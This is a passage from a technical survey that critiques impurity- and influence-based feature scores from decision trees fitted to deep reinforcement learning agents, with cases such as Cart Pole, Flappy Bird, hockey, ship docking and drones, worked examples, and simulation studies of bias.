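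One reason a feature could matter to the network and still score low is that each LMUT copies the Q value of one action, while the network's choice depends on the difference between the two actions' Q values. Suppose a change in pole angle lowers both Q values from 150 to 100, while a change in pole velocity moves the Q value for pushing left from 2 above the value for pushing right to 2 below it. The angle would get nearly all the influence, though only the change in pole velocity affects what the agent does.

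The other possibility is that the tree assigned some of pole velocity's influence to cart velocity. Each push speeds up the cart in one direction and tips the pole in the other, so the two velocities tend to change together, and a tree can split on one where the network uses the other. If so, pole velocity's low score would be misleading even as a measure of its influence on the Q values. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, or whether this network simply made little use of pole velocity.

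### Pixels in Flappy Bird

For Flappy Bird, the features are pixels, so Liu and colleagues show the scores as a map of the screen. They mark every pixel with an influence above 0.008, the mean across all features. The most influential pixels are at the top left, where the bird tends to be. Liu and colleagues interpret this as showing that locating the bird is important.

A pixel can score above average without having much influence. The trees had a few hundred leaves and therefore a few hundred splits, so most of the 6,400 pixels must have scored zero. If the mean includes those zeros, one modest split could be enough for a pixel to appear on the map.

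The network receives four consecutive images, and Liu and colleagues also looked at how the tree's splits are distributed among them. They found that most splits are on the latest image, which the tree often uses to locate the bird and the pipes, while the other three add information about the bird's position and velocity. This makes sense because a single image can't show how fast the bird is moving. But consecutive images are nearly identical, and when two contain the same information, chance variation in the data can determine which one the tree uses. The tree's heavier use of the latest image is therefore only weak evidence that the network also relies on it most.

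### Objects instead of pixels

Three years later, some of the same researchers tried to give the tree better features. *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Sun and colleagues, introduces a framework called Represent And Mimic (RAMi). A RAMi tree also predicts action advantages instead of Q values. Advantages leave out the part of the Q value that all actions share, which removes the first of the two problems with pole velocity.

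RAMi gets its features from a separate neural network called an encoder. The encoder divides each game image into objects, which in Flappy Bird are the background, the pillars and the bird, and describes each object with a few numbers called latent variables. A decoder then redraws the image from these numbers, and training adjusts both until the redrawn image resembles the original. Training doesn't assign meanings to the variables, so the researchers infer them by moving one variable from its lowest to its highest value and watching how the redrawn image changes. One of the bird's variables tracked the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar, and one of the pillars' variables tracked the length of the left pillar.

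The second change is that RAMi grows the tree with Monte Carlo tree search instead of the usual greedy procedure. It builds many candidate trees and scores each on how well it predicts the advantages, minus a penalty for its size. It spends more time on splits that led to good scores but still tries some that it has rarely used, so it can find a split that looks poor at first but allows a much better tree further down.

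The resulting trees are far smaller than those produced by CART, the standard algorithm. The table gives the number of leaves for both in each of three games.

| Game | CART on pixels | CART on learned features | RAMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 1,007 | 204 | 62 |
| Space Invaders | 705 | 375 | 76 |
| Assault | 642 | 315 | 83 |

In Flappy Bird, the learned features alone cut the tree to about a fifth of its size, and the search then cut it to less than a third of that. In the other two games, the search shrank the tree more than the features did. The smaller trees also predict well. In Flappy Bird, RAMi reduced the variance by 0.0853, compared with 0.0851 for CART on pixels. The most accurate tree used pixels and reduced the variance by 0.0959, but it had 1,144 leaves. Liu and colleagues suspect that the learned features blur some distinctions that matter for the action values.

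They go further than earlier work by interpreting the tree causally. One rule from the Flappy Bird tree applies to moving down when one latent variable is at least 0.12. If a second variable is also at least 0.71, the predicted advantage is 0.23, and they describe the second condition as causally related to that advantage.

This reading assumes that the latent variables are independent of each other. If they aren't, a split on one variable can get credit for another's influence. For example, a good player keeps the bird level with the gap between the pillars, so their heights rise and fall together. Even if the network responded only to the gap's height, a tree could predict its output by splitting on the bird's height. That split would be useless if the two heights varied independently. Liu and colleagues argue that independence rules out confounders, which are common causes that make two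 variables move together.

The encoder is trained to produce independent variables, but it may not achieve this. The prior, or starting assumption about the variables, makes them independent only among states with the same action and reward, so they could still be correlated across all states. The two variables interpreted in Flappy Bird also look related. If the bird stays at the same height and the pillar above it gets longer, the distance between the bird and the pillar shrinks.

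The researchers measured whether training the encoder twice produces the same variables. They trained pairs of encoders, matched up the variables and averaged the correlations between them. Their encoder scored higher than a standard one. Without this consistency, the tree could give a different causal explanation after each training run. But a high score doesn't show that the variables are independent, because two encoders could agree perfectly on variables that depend on each other.

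The paper's strongest evidence is an intervention that involves the network itself. Liu and colleagues set the distance variable to zero in every state, had the decoder redraw the images, and ran the network on the new images to get new advantages. They then removed the tree's splits on distance and passed the new data through the rest of the tree. The predicted advantage fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

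This is closer to a test of reliance than anything in the 2018 paper, since the network responded to changed images. But the fall could come from the network's response to the new distance or from removing splits, which also changes which states share a leaf. The method would be more convincing if the network's response were reported separately for each state. The test also depends on the decoder changing only the distance.

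The rest is again judged by the rules of the game. When the bird is close to the upper pillar, the tree gives a larger advantage to moving down, which prevents a crash. Three other kinds of explanation, all based on pixels, also generally point to the distance between the bird and the pillar. Liu and colleagues also surveyed practitioners. They warn that learned features may not have a clear meaning in every game.

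### Shots in ice hockey and soccer

In sports, professionals who know the game can judge the results. Sun, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Cracking the Black Box*, fitted linear model trees to networks that value actions in professional ice hockey and soccer. The networks, which do not choose actions themselves, learned from records of real matches to estimate the probability that the home team scores next, that the away team does, or that neither scores again. Each estimate takes into account the last ten events.

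The importance score is the LMUT influence without the weight bracket. These are the leading features for the value of a shot:

| Sport | Feature | Importance | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey | time remaining | 0.0594 | 248 |
| Ice hockey | puck's position across the rink | 0.0342 | 228 |
| Ice hockey | puck's position along the rink | 0.0265 | 153 |
| Ice hockey | shot blocked | 0.0202 | 12 |
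| Ice hockey | manpower (such as a power play) | 0.0120 | 14 |
| Soccer | shot blocked | 0.0152 | 1 |
| Soccer | time remaining | 0.0071 | 36 |
| Soccer | distance to goal | 0.0014 | 31 |
| Soccer | through ball just before the shot | 0.0008 | 1 |
| Soccer | event duration | 0.0007 | 8 |

The two columns can rank features in opposite ways. In soccer, whether a shot was blocked is the most important feature by variance reduction but ranks near the bottom by number of splits. The tree splits on it only once, and that split reduces variance more than all 36 splits on the time remaining combined.

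Sun and colleagues explain the rankings by the nature of the games. A team is unlikely to score again when little time is left, and its chance of scoring again falls faster in hockey because hockey has more goals. They call the high influence scores for distance and blocked shots unsurprising.

Some of distance's importance comes from how Sun and colleagues prepared the data. Professionals rarely shoot from far away, so a tree trained only on real shots would learn little about the effect of distance. Partly to address this, they took other events, such as passes, replaced the action with a shot and used the network to estimate its value. This is a reasonable way to train the tree on more of the network's behaviour, but it also makes distance's score depend on how many such shots they added.

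A less expected result is that the soccer tree gives a lower value to shots taken right after a through ball, a pass played between defenders into the space behind them. Sun and colleagues present this as an insight for players, that a through ball isn't the best way to set up a goal. But by their description, the tree tests for a through ball on the branch for blocked shots, so the rule may not hold for shots in general. The result could also be a quirk of the network or of the tree, and the score can't be used to distinguish these possibilities.

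The most useful result in the paper was the discovery of a data leak through a score that looked wrong. Sun and colleagues showed hockey experts an early tree that split frequently on event duration, and the experts noticed these splits because they conflicted with what they knew about the game. The researchers then checked the data and found that the step that extracted the durations had leaked information into them, which made duration correlate highly with the Q values. They argue that the leak would have been almost impossible to spot in the network alone.

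The leak was a real error, and someone found it because of the tree. This is better evidence than a ranking that everyone expected, since a tree that only reflected common knowledge about hockey would not be expected to split on duration. It still doesn't establish exactly how the network used the feature, because the leak was in the data, and a tree fitted to the match results without the network might have split on duration too.

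### Docking a ship

The docking studies score features separately for each decision. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) describes the first tree for the Trondheim harbour agent, which is larger than the follow-up's trees with a fixed order of splits. The policy network it approximates has two hidden layers of 400 units and can dock from up to 400 metres away. The tree has 681 leaves at depths between 5 and 15, and its average error is between 7.6% and 9.3% of each output's range.

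Gjærum and colleagues use attributions from the leaf formulas to follow one docking from start to finish. For roughly the first 250 steps, the vessel's position and heading relative to the berth dominate. Until about step 750, the attributions then change quickly, with no clear pattern. Once the vessel arrives, it repeats a cycle of small movements, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle get the highest attributions for all five outputs.

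They argue that the last of these results is correct. Once the vessel has arrived, its distances to the berth are almost constant, while the obstacle features, the turning rate and the network's outputs keep changing. They reason that, since feed-forward networks are one-to-one, the changing inputs must be causing the changes in output, and so these features are the correct explanation.

The premise is false, because a continuous function from nine inputs to five outputs can't be one-to-one. Many different states must lead to the same action. But the argument only requires that the same input always produces the same output, so if the output changes, at least one of the changing inputs must be responsible.

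But that doesn't show which one. Three features were changing most, and the tree gave high scores to two of them. A feature that never changes can also get the highest score, because the attribution multiplies a feature's current value by its weight.

The formula alone could have produced much of the pattern. The attributions for the two distances shrink towards zero at the berth whatever the weights are, while the direction of the nearest obstacle can be far from zero. The scores may still describe the network accurately, but this check was very unlikely to fail.

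In the follow-up, Gjærum and colleagues reduced the errors considerably. A tree with 312 leaves had an average error of 1.3% to 2.2% of each output's range. They note that the attributions would be guaranteed correct only if the tree replaced the network and steered the vessel. They would have preferred this, but the network still steered better.

### A team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) work with several agents at once. Their simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other short coded messages and try to capture three targets without colliding. For each drone, they fitted a classification tree to 100,000 of the network's decisions. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases.

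The main purpose was to prove properties of the trees, such as a low probability of collision, using software that can't handle the networks directly, and the feature scores are a by-product. The distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of the splits, communication degree (the number of other drones within radio range) for 12%, and the distance to the boundary for 9%. Farooq and Iqbal call this an interpretable audit trail for the controller's behaviour.

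The soccer tree illustrates why split counts are a poor basis for an audit. Each of these trees has about 1,800 splits, and a decision passes through at most 15 of them. A split that affects every decision counts the same as one that affects only a handful. The three leading features also account for only 39% of the splits, and the trees use 32 to 38 features in all.

A more basic problem is that the trees and the networks have different inputs. The networks receive 14 numbers, including the drone's position and velocity, along with the other drones' messages. Trees fitted to the 14 numbers alone matched the networks only 78.2% of the time, so Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 new features. Adding 15 spatial features raised the match to 89.4%, adding message features raised it to 94.7%, and adding the remaining features, which describe the task, raised it to 97.9%. These gains show what the tree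 needs to copy the network well, though the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the feature groups were added.

The top feature, target distance, is one of the new ones. A drone senses a target only within two cells, so the network would have to infer a more distant target's location from messages and its memory of earlier steps. The tree receives the distance itself, which the researchers calculate from the true positions. The 18% therefore can't mean that the network relies on target distance as an input. At most, the network computes something similar from what it does receive, or its actions correlate with the distance for another reason.

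Farooq and Iqbal also ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared them with the trees. The probabilities of the safety properties they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The probability of a collision, for example, was 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks. This supports their claims about safety, but the comparison only covers what happens to the drones, and two controllers can avoid collisions equally well while using different information.

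### Agreement with expectations

In most of these cases, people expect a feature to matter, see that its score is high, and conclude that the score describes the network. But the score would often be high even if it described only the task. The Q values of a well-trained network are close to the returns the agent gets. If returns in Mountain Car depend strongly on velocity, then so do the Q values of any network that predicts them well, and a tree fitted to those values will tend to split on velocity. This would happen whether the network used the velocity feature or an exact copy of it.

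We also learn little from a feature ranking that seems right when the opposite ranking would have seemed right too. In Mountain Car, velocity ranked first, which makes sense because the car needs speed to get up the hill. But it would have made as much sense for position to rank first, because the Q value reflects the number of steps left and a car near the flag has few left.

As a control, researchers could fit a second tree with the same settings to the returns recorded in play, without using the network, and compare the two sets of scores. If the scores match, the ranking could have come from the task alone. Otherwise, researchers should test the features whose scores differ on the network. The experts who objected to event duration were making a similar comparison informally, using their knowledge of hockey instead of a second tree.

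## What the definitions alone imply

Some limits of influence scores follow from the formulas alone, so a few invented examples can show them without the new data needed to fit a control tree. Unless stated otherwise, the trees in these examples have constant leaves, and the score is the size-weighted decrease in impurity, with impurity measured by variance.

### Value and choice

Suppose an agent has two actions and sees two features, *x* and *y*, each equal to 1 or −1. All four combinations are equally common. The teacher's Q values are 10*x* + *y* for action 1 and 10*x* − *y* for action 2.

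| x | y | Q value of action 1 | Q value of action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 9 | action 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 9 | 11 | action 2 |
| −1 | 1 | −9 | −11 | action 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −11 | −9 | action 2 |

The choice of action depends only on *y*. But the Q values of action 1 have a variance of 101, and a split on *x* removes 100 of it, which leaves 1 for the splits on *y*. So *x* gets 99% of the score. The LMUT formula counts the splits on *y* at full size in both branches and can also double them, but even then *y* gets less than 4%.

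The tree's values are correct, since the agent can expect 20 more reward when *x* is 1 than when it is −1, but the score doesn't explain what the agent does. This may be why pole velocity ranked last in Cart Pole.

The obvious fix is to imitate a quantity more closely tied to the choice of action. RAMi, a later method by Liu and colleagues, imitates action advantages. In the example, the value of a state is the Q value of its better action, 10*x* + 1, so the advantage of action 1 is *y* − 1. Because *x* cancels, all the influence is attributed to *y*.

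Advantages still measure how far apart the actions' values are, which can vary without affecting which action the agent chooses. For example, a third action could have a Q value of 10*x* − 50 + 10*z*, where *z* is another feature equal to 1 or −1. The agent would never take this action, but its advantage would be −51 + 10*z*, with a variance of 100. The other two advantages have a variance of 1 each, so adding up the scores from the three trees would give *z* 98% of the total.

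A tree fitted to the teacher's actions avoids this, because it only has to predict which action ranks highest, but the fitting counts all mistakes equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) illustrates the problem with a row of states. The teacher walks left until it is almost at the end, then steps down and collects a large reward. A policy that always goes left matches the teacher everywhere except at that last turn, but gets no reward. Counting wrong actions still ranks it above a policy that always goes right, which disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but finds a reward at the other end that is only slightly smaller than the teacher's.

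Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives each state a weight:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

VIPER weights each state by how much reward the worst available action would lose. It starts with states from the teacher's play. In each later round, it runs the latest tree, records the action the teacher would have taken in each state, and adds these to the data. It then resamples the data according to the weights and trains a new tree with CART. It keeps the best tree from all the rounds. DAgger, the older algorithm it builds on, collects states in much the same way but, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, uses only the teacher's actions and not its Q values. On a version of the game Pong with seven features, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly, while DAgger needed 7,967.

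The weights change the scores as well as the size of the tree. Suppose 90% of states are calm and 10% are critical. In calm states, the right action depends on feature *u*, and a mistake lowers the return by 1. In critical states, it depends on feature *v*, and a mistake lowers the return by 100. Each of the two actions is right in half the states of each group. A tree that separates the groups and then splits each once gives *u* 90% of the score. After VIPER's resampling, critical states make up 92% of the data, and *v* gets 92% of the score. Weighting therefore shifts the score from the features behind the agent's usual decisions to those behind the decisions where mistakes lose the most return.

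VIPER's weight is a rough measure of the stakes, because it uses the worst available action rather than the mistake the tree is likely to make. In the row of states, trying to step in an unavailable direction ends the episode. The worst action therefore loses the whole reward in almost every state, so the weights are nearly equal and do little to correct the count of wrong actions. When a teacher outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as Q values. The weight then depends on how unlikely the teacher's least likely action is, which indicates the stakes only as well as the probabilities do.

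It is easy to confuse the value of a state with the quality of the choice made there. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) imitate a network with linear policies, each covering the states closest to a chosen point. They add policies where the teacher's value network gives the current policy's action a low Q value. But a low Q value can mean that the state is bad whatever the agent does. In the first example, the right action is worth −9 when *x* is −1, and the wrong action is worth 9 when *x* is 1, so their criterion would add policies where the imitation was already perfect before adding any where it was wrong. Subtracting the value of the teacher's own action would fix this.

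### Features that stand in for each other

Chance determines whether the tree attributes influence to the original velocity feature or its copy, but with a slightly different set of features, the algorithm will consistently choose the wrong one.

Suppose the teacher's Q value is *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are independent and each equal to 1 or −1. A third feature, *c*, equals their sum in every visited state, but the teacher doesn't use it. The Q values have a variance of 2. Splitting on *a* or *b* reduces it by 1, while splitting on *c* reduces it by 1.33, so the tree splits on *c*. A second split on *c* removes the remaining variance. The tree then predicts every Q value perfectly, but gives 100% of the score to *c*. A tree favours any feature that summarises several others, because one split on that feature can replace several splits on the others.

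In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes this a general objection to explaining one model with another. An explanation model can perform almost identically to the original and still use completely different features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race. Rudin says it is entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race beyond those correlations. She suggests calling such explanation models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

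Her objection shows that a good imitation can use the wrong features, but not how often this happens. The objection also depends on where the tree and the network agree. If they matched on every possible combination of feature values, changing any feature would have the same effect on both, so they would rely on exactly the same features. Rudin would reply that nobody would then need the network. In practice, people check the match on visited states, and substitute features are a problem because those states don't distinguish them from the features the network uses.

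One remedy is to add states in which *c* is random. A network gives an output for any input, so a researcher can randomise *c* in recorded states and compute the teacher's Q values for the results. This helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose 5% of the training states have a random *c*, drawn from its usual values. The tree still splits on *c* first, because that split reduces the variance by 1.20, more than a split on *a* or *b* would. If the tree grows until every leaf is pure, it will match the teacher on all combinations of the three features, and changing *c* alone will never change its output. Yet *c* still gets at least 60% of the score, because the first split counts for that much even after later splits make it redundant. The researcher would have to randomise *c* in more than about 13% of the states for the first split to be on *a* or *b* instead.

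So a high influence score doesn't even guarantee that the tree relies on the feature. Changing the feature in the tree's input and checking whether the output changes is a better test, and it takes almost no computation.

Some of the added states are combinations of feature values that can't occur. The teacher never learned what to do in them, so its outputs there may be arbitrary. A tree trained on many such states will use splits on behaviour that never affects the agent.

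Growing many randomised trees doesn't solve the problem either. *Null importance* gives an example with two interchangeable features. Some trees split on one and some on the other, so both get positive scores, although neither adds anything once the other is known. These scores reflect the information in the features more fairly, but they don't identify which feature the teacher uses.

The other option is to deploy the tree instead of the network. The tree then chooses the agent's actions, so it no longer matters which feature the network would have used. If the tree's output depends on *c*, a faulty *c* sensor will affect the agent. Rudin similarly recommends using an interpretable model from the start for high-stakes decisions. She argues that such models are often as accurate as complicated ones when the features are meaningful, though her examples come from prediction, not control.

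Bastani and colleagues built VIPER to produce trees for deployment. For a simplified game of Pong, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes that scored as well as the network in test games. They then used a theorem prover to check whether the tree could ever lose, and found that it could when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle oscillated and might miss. The network didn't make this mistake, so analyzing the network would not have found the flaw. They repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, a more direct fix than anyone could have made to the network, and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

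Deploying the tree is only an option if it performs well enough. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that methods like VIPER produce poor policies when a tree can't approximate the teacher well, and the docking researchers kept their network for that reason. Deploying the tree also doesn't change the influence formula, so a deployed tree fitted to Q values can still give 99% of the score to a feature that never changes an action.

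### Interactions

The effect of one feature can depend on another. For example, a car may have to straighten up in a parking space. Let *e* be 1 if the car needs to turn to the left and −1 if to the right, and let *g* be 1 in forward gear and −1 in reverse. Steering left turns the car to the left when it moves forward and to the right when it reverses, so the Q value of steering left could be *eg*.

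If the four combinations are equally common, the Q values have a variance of 1. Splitting on *e* doesn't reduce it, because each half still contains as many 1s as −1s. Splitting each half on *g* then removes all the variance. The score is 100% for *g* and zero for *e*, although the tree tests *e* at its root and changing either feature always reverses the sign of the output. If the tree split on *g* first, the scores would be reversed. If the algorithm only makes splits that reduce the variance, it stops at the root and both features score zero. With real data, chance imbalances between the four combinations usually determine which of these outcomes occurs.

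*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* (2020) finds a similar pattern in a more general model where the features multiply. Two trees can divide the states in exactly the same way, yet in each tree the feature that comes second gets the higher score. Judging features by how near the top they appear doesn't solve this, because when features interact, the first splits don't always reduce the variance most. Early splits do reduce it more when the features' effects add up.

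The problem can occur without perfect symmetry. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes a function of two features whose output is 2.03 whenever $X_2$ is negative. Otherwise, the output is 1 if $X_1$ is negative and 2 if it is positive. A tree that tests $X_2$ first and a tree that tests $X_1$ first give the same output for every input. With the proportions of states in the example, the two first splits are almost equally good, leaving variances of 0.160 and 0.158 respectively, so a slightly different sample could produce either tree. The same numbers give $X_1$ 79% of the variance reduction in the tree that tests $X_2$ first and 22% in the tree that tests $X_1$ first.

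These two trees have perfect fidelity to each other, but their scores differ because impurity decrease depends on how a tree arranges its splits as well as on the function it computes. The difference does not involve substitutes.

Shapley values handle the parking example better. In a state where both features are 1, revealing either feature first leaves the expected output at 0, and revealing the second raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature an attribution of 1/2. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) argues that Shapley values are the only attributions of their kind that are locally accurate and consistent and assign zero to missing features.

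The usual shortcut for computing Shapley values makes them depend partly on the tree's structure again. The version of Tree SHAP that sends a state down the tree ranks $X_1$ and $X_2$ in opposite orders for the two trees in at least 27% of states, even though the trees compute the same function. Interventional Shapley values are the same for both trees, because they depend only on the function and the distribution of the features.

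A better search for splits, such as RAMi's, can find the pair of splits on *e* and *g*, whereas a greedy algorithm might never make the first one. But if the score still credits each split with its own variance reduction, the second feature gets all the credit.

### The choice of states

A feature can only reduce variance if its value varies across the states. Feature scores will therefore differ between sets of states, even when the teacher is the same and the tree copies it perfectly on all of them.

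Suppose a drone's Q value for some action falls by 10 when it is off course and by another 5 when the wind is strong. The two conditions are independent, and the wind is strong half the time. Early in training, the drone is also off course half the time, but the trained network keeps it on course in 98% of states. A tree that steers slightly worse than the network lets the drone drift off course more often.

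| Source of the states | Share of states off course | Score for being off course | Score for wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of training | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Teacher's own play | 2% | 24% | 76% |
| Tree's own play | 10% | 59% | 41% |

The teacher's function is the same in every row. A condition that lowers the Q value by *d* in a share *p* of states adds $d^2p(1-p)$ to the variance, so being off course adds 25 in the first row and only 1.96 in the second.

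Being off course is rare because the network reacts to it. The better a controller holds a quantity steady, the less that quantity varies and the lower its score. A perfect controller would keep it constant, so the feature would score zero even though the controller monitors it most closely.

Liu and colleagues trained LMUTs both on the record of training and on active play, but published only one set of scores for each task, so readers cannot tell how much the choice of states affected the scores. They listed sampling strategies for active play as a topic for future work. VIPER's data are even harder to interpret. As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes, each round samples states by following the tree from the previous round and adds them to the data from earlier rounds. The final data set therefore combines states visited by a series of trees, reweighted by how serious a mistake would be in each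 state, and would match the states visited by any single policy only by coincidence.

The right set of states depends on the purpose. Describing normal operation calls for the states the teacher visits, while studying recovery from rare failures calls for states where things have gone wrong. If the tree will be deployed, the relevant states are those it visits itself. To see how much the choice matters, a researcher can keep the tree fixed, send several sets of states through it, and recompute the variances at each node. Any change in the scores then comes from the states, because the splits are the same.

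### Reading a score

**A score of zero** means that no split on the feature reduced the variance on the sampled states. The tree can still use the feature, as the parking example shows. If the feature appears nowhere in the tree, including the leaf models, the tree doesn't rely on it. The same holds for the teacher only if the tree and the teacher match on every combination of feature values, or at least on every combination of interest.

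A feature's absence from a tree can also support the conclusion that the task doesn't require it. One of Bastani and colleagues' trees has a single split and gets the maximum reward in a version of Cart Pole where the cart also has to move to the right. At least three of the four features are missing from the tree and score zero, so an agent can do that task without them, although the network the tree was trained to imitate may still use all four.

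**A high score** means that splitting on the feature separated the target values well at those points in that tree, on those states. The feature therefore carries information about the teacher's outputs. The teacher may rely on it, or on something that varies with it. If the targets were Q values, the feature may not affect which action the teacher takes.

A ranking also depends on all of these conditions, and a wide gap between two features' scores doesn't make their order reliable. In the pair of trees that compute the same function, the top feature has nearly four times the score of the other, but the top feature is different in each tree. A ranking can still help a researcher decide which features to test on the network first, as long as they also test the features near the bottom.

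## Simulations and repeated fits

The examples above assumed exact variances. A real algorithm estimates them from a finite sample, so some splits are due to chance and add to the scores. Simulations are a good way to study this because the researcher who generates the data knows which features matter.

### Useless features with positive scores

Suppose a node holds *n* states, and we cut it in two using a feature unrelated to the target. The target's average will still differ a little between the two sides by chance. On average, the cut therefore removes 1/(*n* − 1) of the node's variance, or 0.8% with 120 states. But the tree algorithm tries every possible cut on every feature and keeps the best one, so a feature with more possible cuts is more likely to produce a large reduction by chance.

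Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, compare choosing the best of many cuts to running many statistical tests and reporting only the best result. A cut divides a feature's categories into two groups. Two categories allow one cut, four unordered categories allow seven, and 20 allow 524,287. If a single useless cut has a 5% chance of looking good, the best of seven independent cuts has a 30% chance. The seven cuts overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

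Strobl and colleagues simulated 120 examples with a yes-or-no outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. At first the outcome was a coin flip unrelated to any feature. Over 1,000 runs, the impurity scores from random forests were strongly biased towards the continuous feature and the features with many categories. They then made the binary feature informative, so that the chance of a "yes" was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Its average impurity score rose only slightly, and it still didn't stand out from the uninformative features.

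Permutation importance did better, giving useless features scores of about zero on average. But the scores of useless features with many categories varied more from run to run, so one of them could rank first in a single run. When the informative feature had only a weak effect (45% against 55%), standard forests ranked it first in 19% to 24% of runs, compared with the 20% expected from picking one of the five features at random.

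Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, repeated the null experiment with 1,000 examples and forests of 100 trees, each at most five levels deep. None of the five features had any predictive power, but all five got positive scores. Any feature the trees split on would get a positive score, because a split never increases impurity on its own training data, so chance splits can raise a score but not lower it.

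The order of the useless features was also consistent over 100 repetitions. Among the categorical features, those with more categories scored higher. The continuous feature often came first when the target was a number, while the feature with 20 categories came first when the target was a label. Zhou and Hooker got these rankings by turning each category into its own yes-or-no feature and adding up the scores. When they instead treated the categories as ordered numbers, which allows fewer cuts, the continuous feature came first for both kinds of target, so the encoding of a useless feature affects its rank.

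They also measured how strong a real effect has to be to overcome the bias. With a numerical target, the binary feature ranked first only once it explained about 8% of the target's variance.

### Scoring on data the tree has not seen

A tree that picks its splits and scores them on the same data can overstate how useful those splits are. Zhou and Hooker's correction scores the splits on held-out data as well.

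For example, suppose a split divides a node into two equal halves, with averages of 1 and −1 in the training data. The split reduces the training variance by 1. If the feature is useless, both halves will average about 0 in held-out data, so predicting 1 and −1 will increase the mean squared error by 1. If the effect is real, the held-out averages will also be about 1 and −1, and the error will fall by 1. Zhou and Hooker add the training reduction to the held-out reduction, which gives 0 for the useless feature and 2 for the real one. Using the held-out reduction alone would give the useless feature −1, which overcorrects.

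For labels, they replace the Gini index with $1 - \sum_k p_k p'_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of label *k* in the node's training data and $p'_k$ is its share in the held-out data. They prove that both corrected scores average zero for a feature unrelated to the target in every region the tree could form.

In a harder simulation, they used ten features with different numbers of values, and only one of them, a binary feature, carried any signal. They also tested two other corrections. Conditional inference forests, which Strobl and colleagues recommend, use a statistical test that accounts for each feature's number of categories to pick a feature before looking for a cut. The method from Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, builds on the idea of adding fake features with the same structure as the real ones to estimate how much of each score is due to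 chance. The table gives the average rank of the informative feature, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Score | Shallow trees, number | Shallow trees, label | Deep trees, number | Deep trees, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard impurity decrease | 3.71 | 4.10 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Held-out correction | 1.47 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.69 |
| Conditional inference forest | 1.57 | 1.32 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| Nembrini and colleagues | 1.54 | 1.64 | 2.46 | 1.93 |

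With trees ten levels deep, the standard score ranked the only useful feature last every time. Deep trees have many small nodes, where a cut can remove a large share of the variance by chance.

A recent proposal keeps the tree as it is and measures how fragile its Shapley values are. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, ask how far a feature's value could move if a few more examples with unknown labels arrived in the leaves. If *n* of the *N* examples in a leaf belong to a class, and *m* more arrive, the leaf's predicted probability for that class could be anywhere in

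$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right]$$

If a leaf's prediction is 20 out of 60, one extra example moves it from 0.33 to between 0.33 and 0.34. If it is 2 out of 6, the range is 0.29 to 0.43. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so an algorithm can find the worst case by placing the extra examples one at a time, each in the leaf where it shifts the value most. Zhu and colleagues then score each feature by the smallest magnitude its Shapley value could have, which penalises features whose values depend on small leaves.

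The simulation used 2,000 examples with 50 features, five of them informative. A randomly chosen informative feature outscored a randomly chosen uninformative one 82% of the time with ordinary Shapley values and 83% with the cautious version. A correction that uses held-out examples reached 85%. These are averages over five repetitions, so the cautious version's one-point gain could be due to chance.

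### When the labels come from a network

Most of these simulations had noisy targets and a fixed amount of data. A mimic tree has better data, because a deterministic network always gives the same output for the same state and researchers can collect as many states as they have time for. Liu and colleagues used 30,000 transitions in active play. In a node that size, an arbitrary split on a useless feature removes about 0.003% of the variance. As the tree splits on useful features, it also leaves less variance for chance splits to remove, whereas noise in the labels would remain however well the tree fits.

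So the bias should be much weaker for a mimic tree, but several common choices can bring it back. One is to record only the action the policy samples. If the policy accelerates left with probability 0.7 in some state, even a perfect tree will get 30% of those labels wrong, and its deeper splits will start fitting the noise. Recording the probabilities avoids this.

Small leaves can also inflate a feature's influence. In a node with six states, an arbitrary, useless split removes 20% of the variance on average, and the best of several such splits removes more. Size-weighted impurity decrease gives these splits little weight, but the LMUT formula counts them in full.

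The number of independent states can also be smaller than the number of transitions. A competent Mountain Car agent needs about 100 steps per episode, so 30,000 transitions come from about 300 episodes. If a feature stays constant within an episode, such as a randomly chosen wind strength, the tree is fitted to only about 300 independent values of it.

Many tasks mix binary and continuous features. Sun and colleagues' hockey tree, for example, split far more often on the time remaining than on whether the shot was blocked. The bias would produce this pattern, but so would a real effect that changes smoothly over the game, because a tree needs many splits to approximate a smooth curve and only one to separate two categories.

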